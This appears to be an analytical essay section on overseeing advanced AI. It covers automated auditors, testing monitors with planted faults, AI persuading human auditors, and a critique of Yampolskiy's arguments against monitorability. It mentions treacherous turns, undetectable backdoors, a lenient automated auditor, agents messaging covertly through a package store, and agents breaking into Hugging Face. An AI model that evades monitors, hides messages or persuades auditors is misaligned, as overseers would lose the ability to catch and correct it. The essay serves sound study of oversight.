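If people can't read everything, AI systems will have to do most of the auditing, and they are becoming capable of some of it. Part of an auditor's job is to repeat somebody else's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. But watching a training run for technical problems is much easier than catching a model that is trying to hide something.

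Automated auditors also need resources, mostly computing power. Mint reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems themselves drove.

An automated auditor can share the faults of the system it audits, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done when it read the records of the Hugging Face attack too leniently. Yampolskiy (2024) warns in *On monitorability of AI* that making a monitor intelligent enough to understand an advanced system may make the monitor itself hard to understand and control. Its developers would then need an even more intelligent monitor to watch it, which could lead to an arms race between monitors and the systems they monitor.

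People can still test a monitor more capable than they are by planting faults in the records, as in the auditing games. Someone who plants a stolen password in a transcript knows whether the monitor found it, even if she couldn't have found it herself. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent planted faults, then by the rule of three its miss rate for faults of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

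Testing monitors with planted faults avoids the need for an endless chain of auditors, at least for known kinds of misconduct. It can't measure how well a monitor finds kinds that nobody has thought of. A capable monitor might also recognise the planted faults and check them more carefully, much as models behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers could make the faults harder to recognise by copying them from real incidents and planting them in ordinary traffic.

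### Persuading the judge

Even with good monitors, someone has to decide how to act on their findings, and a persuasive AI system might influence that decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people across four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000.

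The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the proposal than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching brought no statistically significant improvement, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

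The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

An auditor who questions a model about its own conduct is in a similar position to these participants, and the paper names the persuasion of human auditors as a risk. She may receive more claims than she has time to check, and find their number convincing. But the participants were giving opinions on political questions, whereas an auditor can often compare a claim with a log or run a test. The participants also heard only one side, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more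 about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An expert auditor would probably be harder to persuade than the average participant, though this modest difference doesn't suggest that knowledge makes anyone immune.

The results support some simple precautions. Auditors can limit the length of a model's answers, wait before deciding, and give a rival critic the chance to reply. They can also judge a case from the records without talking to the model under investigation. Limiting length doesn't make AI harmless as a persuader, though, since the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

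If honest arguments are easier to make convincing, a rival critic could do more than slow down a persuasive model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers preliminary support for this premise. In its experiment, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched the views they had given beforehand. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment did not test whether judges end up with the truth, and a model with a sincere but mistaken view would have the same advantage.

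### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that better monitors can't solve the problem. He defines monitorability as the ability to observe, understand and predict an AI system's behaviour well enough to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and intervene before they occur. Formally, a monitor would have to predict, for any input, which combination of advanced capabilities the system might display. He argues that nobody can do this reliably for advanced AI, and gives many reasons that he presents as largely independent.

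1. People are too slow. An AI system can act in milliseconds, before a supervisor has understood what it is doing.
2. New abilities appear without warning. An ability may stay hidden until somebody happens to give the model the right input, and nobody can test for an ability they haven't thought of.
3. A system may behave well because it knows that people are watching, then turn on them once it is powerful enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".
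4. Some complex systems have no shortcut to prediction. The only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step, a property that the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.
5. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for certain machine-learning models.
6. Systems may go on learning after release, so a test result can go out of date.
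7. A more capable agent can monitor a less capable one, but not the other way round.

Yampolskiy adds more speculative arguments, including one from consciousness. Nobody can directly observe what an AI system feels, if it feels anything. But a monitor can detect that an agent has stolen a password without knowing what the agent feels.

Automated monitors address much of the concern about speed. Anthropic's monitor, for example, checks actions before agents carry them out, though it would still have to understand what it was checking. The concern about hidden abilities is harder to answer because developers keep finding abilities they hadn't predicted. But a monitor may catch a model using an ability that no tester foresaw. For example, a company could have noticed its agents sharing messages through a package store even if it had never imagined they would.

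Recent evidence that models behave differently in tests partly supports the worry about a treacherous turn. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to reduce emissions only when they were being tested. The example also counts against his conclusion, because researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. But they did this only after the cars had been on sale for years, which would be far too late if the hidden fault were a plan to escape human control.

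Computational irreducibility may prevent anyone from predicting everything a system will do, but people can still limit what it can do. Nobody can predict every move a strong chess program will make, yet its owner can be sure it won't empty her bank account if it has no access to the account. Developers weaken this protection whenever they give agents more access.

The backdoor result is a mathematical proof, but it is narrower than the general claim. It concerns a developer who deliberately hides a backdoor, using cryptography to make it practically impossible to find. Faults that arise by accident in training may be easier to find. The proof still shows that inspecting a finished model can't always expose a dishonest developer, even if the auditor sees all of the model's code. In one version, the developer uses an agreed training method and agreed data but plants the backdoor by tampering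 with the random numbers used in training. An auditor could prevent this by supplying those numbers and watching the training, which is an argument for embedding evaluators early.

Yampolskiy's claim that less capable agents can't monitor more capable ones is too strong. A simple program can check a proof it couldn't have written, and an accountant can catch a cleverer embezzler by finding that the totals don't match. The claim is more plausible when the misconduct leaves no trace the overseer would recognise.

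### Guarantees and useful monitoring

Together, the arguments make a good case that monitoring can't guarantee the safety of an advanced system, but they don't show that monitoring is useless. Yampolskiy's more careful claim is that nobody can reliably foresee *some* capabilities, though he sometimes writes as though monitoring were impossible. He also lists measures that could make advanced systems "somewhat safer", including comprehensive logs, red-teaming and AI systems that monitor one another.

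Computer science has an example of the same distinction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still prove that particular programs stop, and they can write programs in ways that make this easy to prove. Yampolskiy cites a similar result, that an observer cannot *always* tell from a robot's program whether the robot will obey a set of rules. This leaves open how often an observer can tell, and whether developers could build only systems for which she can.

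Regulators of other dangerous technologies accept some risk. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for AI with any confidence. This matters most where one failure would be irreversible. A monitor that catches 99% of attempted frauds is very valuable to a bank, which can absorb the losses from the rest. But if a single escape by an AI system could end human control of AI, a 99% catch rate would be dangerously low, and people would have good reason to keep such systems away from critical equipment or not build them yet.

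### Slowing development to suit the overseers

Developers could slow down until oversight catches up, instead of trying to make oversight faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before shows why this appeals to people who worry about oversight. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress during an 11-week evaluation as it used to make in 22 weeks, and a new model may replace the one being evaluated before the report appears.

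Pacing AI development requires a way to measure progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a shared metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material set aside for testing (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. Companies could compare these figures and agree on how fast perplexity should fall. But the post acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow development without showing which model would be dangerous, as Yampolskiy's argument about hidden abilities would suggest.

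A pacing rule should also depend on how well overseers perform. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and whether people's ability to oversee that research is keeping up. A rule could, for example, require monitors to catch an agreed share of planted faults in the current model before a company trains a stronger one. OpenAI has made a promise of this type, not to accept a further fall in monitorability beyond some limit, but outsiders can't enforce the limit because the company hasn't published it.

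Such a rule would be safer if it were based on measurements rather than forecasts, because even well-informed people have misjudged the pace. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Forecasts may also overstate the pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long AI systems can work unaided on real research. He writes that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had implied.

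If Naam is right, overseers have more time than METR's figures suggest before AI can run research on its own, but they may have less time to prepare for misconduct. An employer wants an agent that succeeds four times out of five, while an attacker with thousands of agents may need only one success. Agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were far from reliable enough to replace a research department.

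Getting rivals to slow down together remains difficult. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei asked in September for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace development safely on their own, and President Trump rejected new rules. A voluntary slowdown lets each company decide whether its own oversight is good enough, and a company with poor monitors will find fewer reasons to stop.
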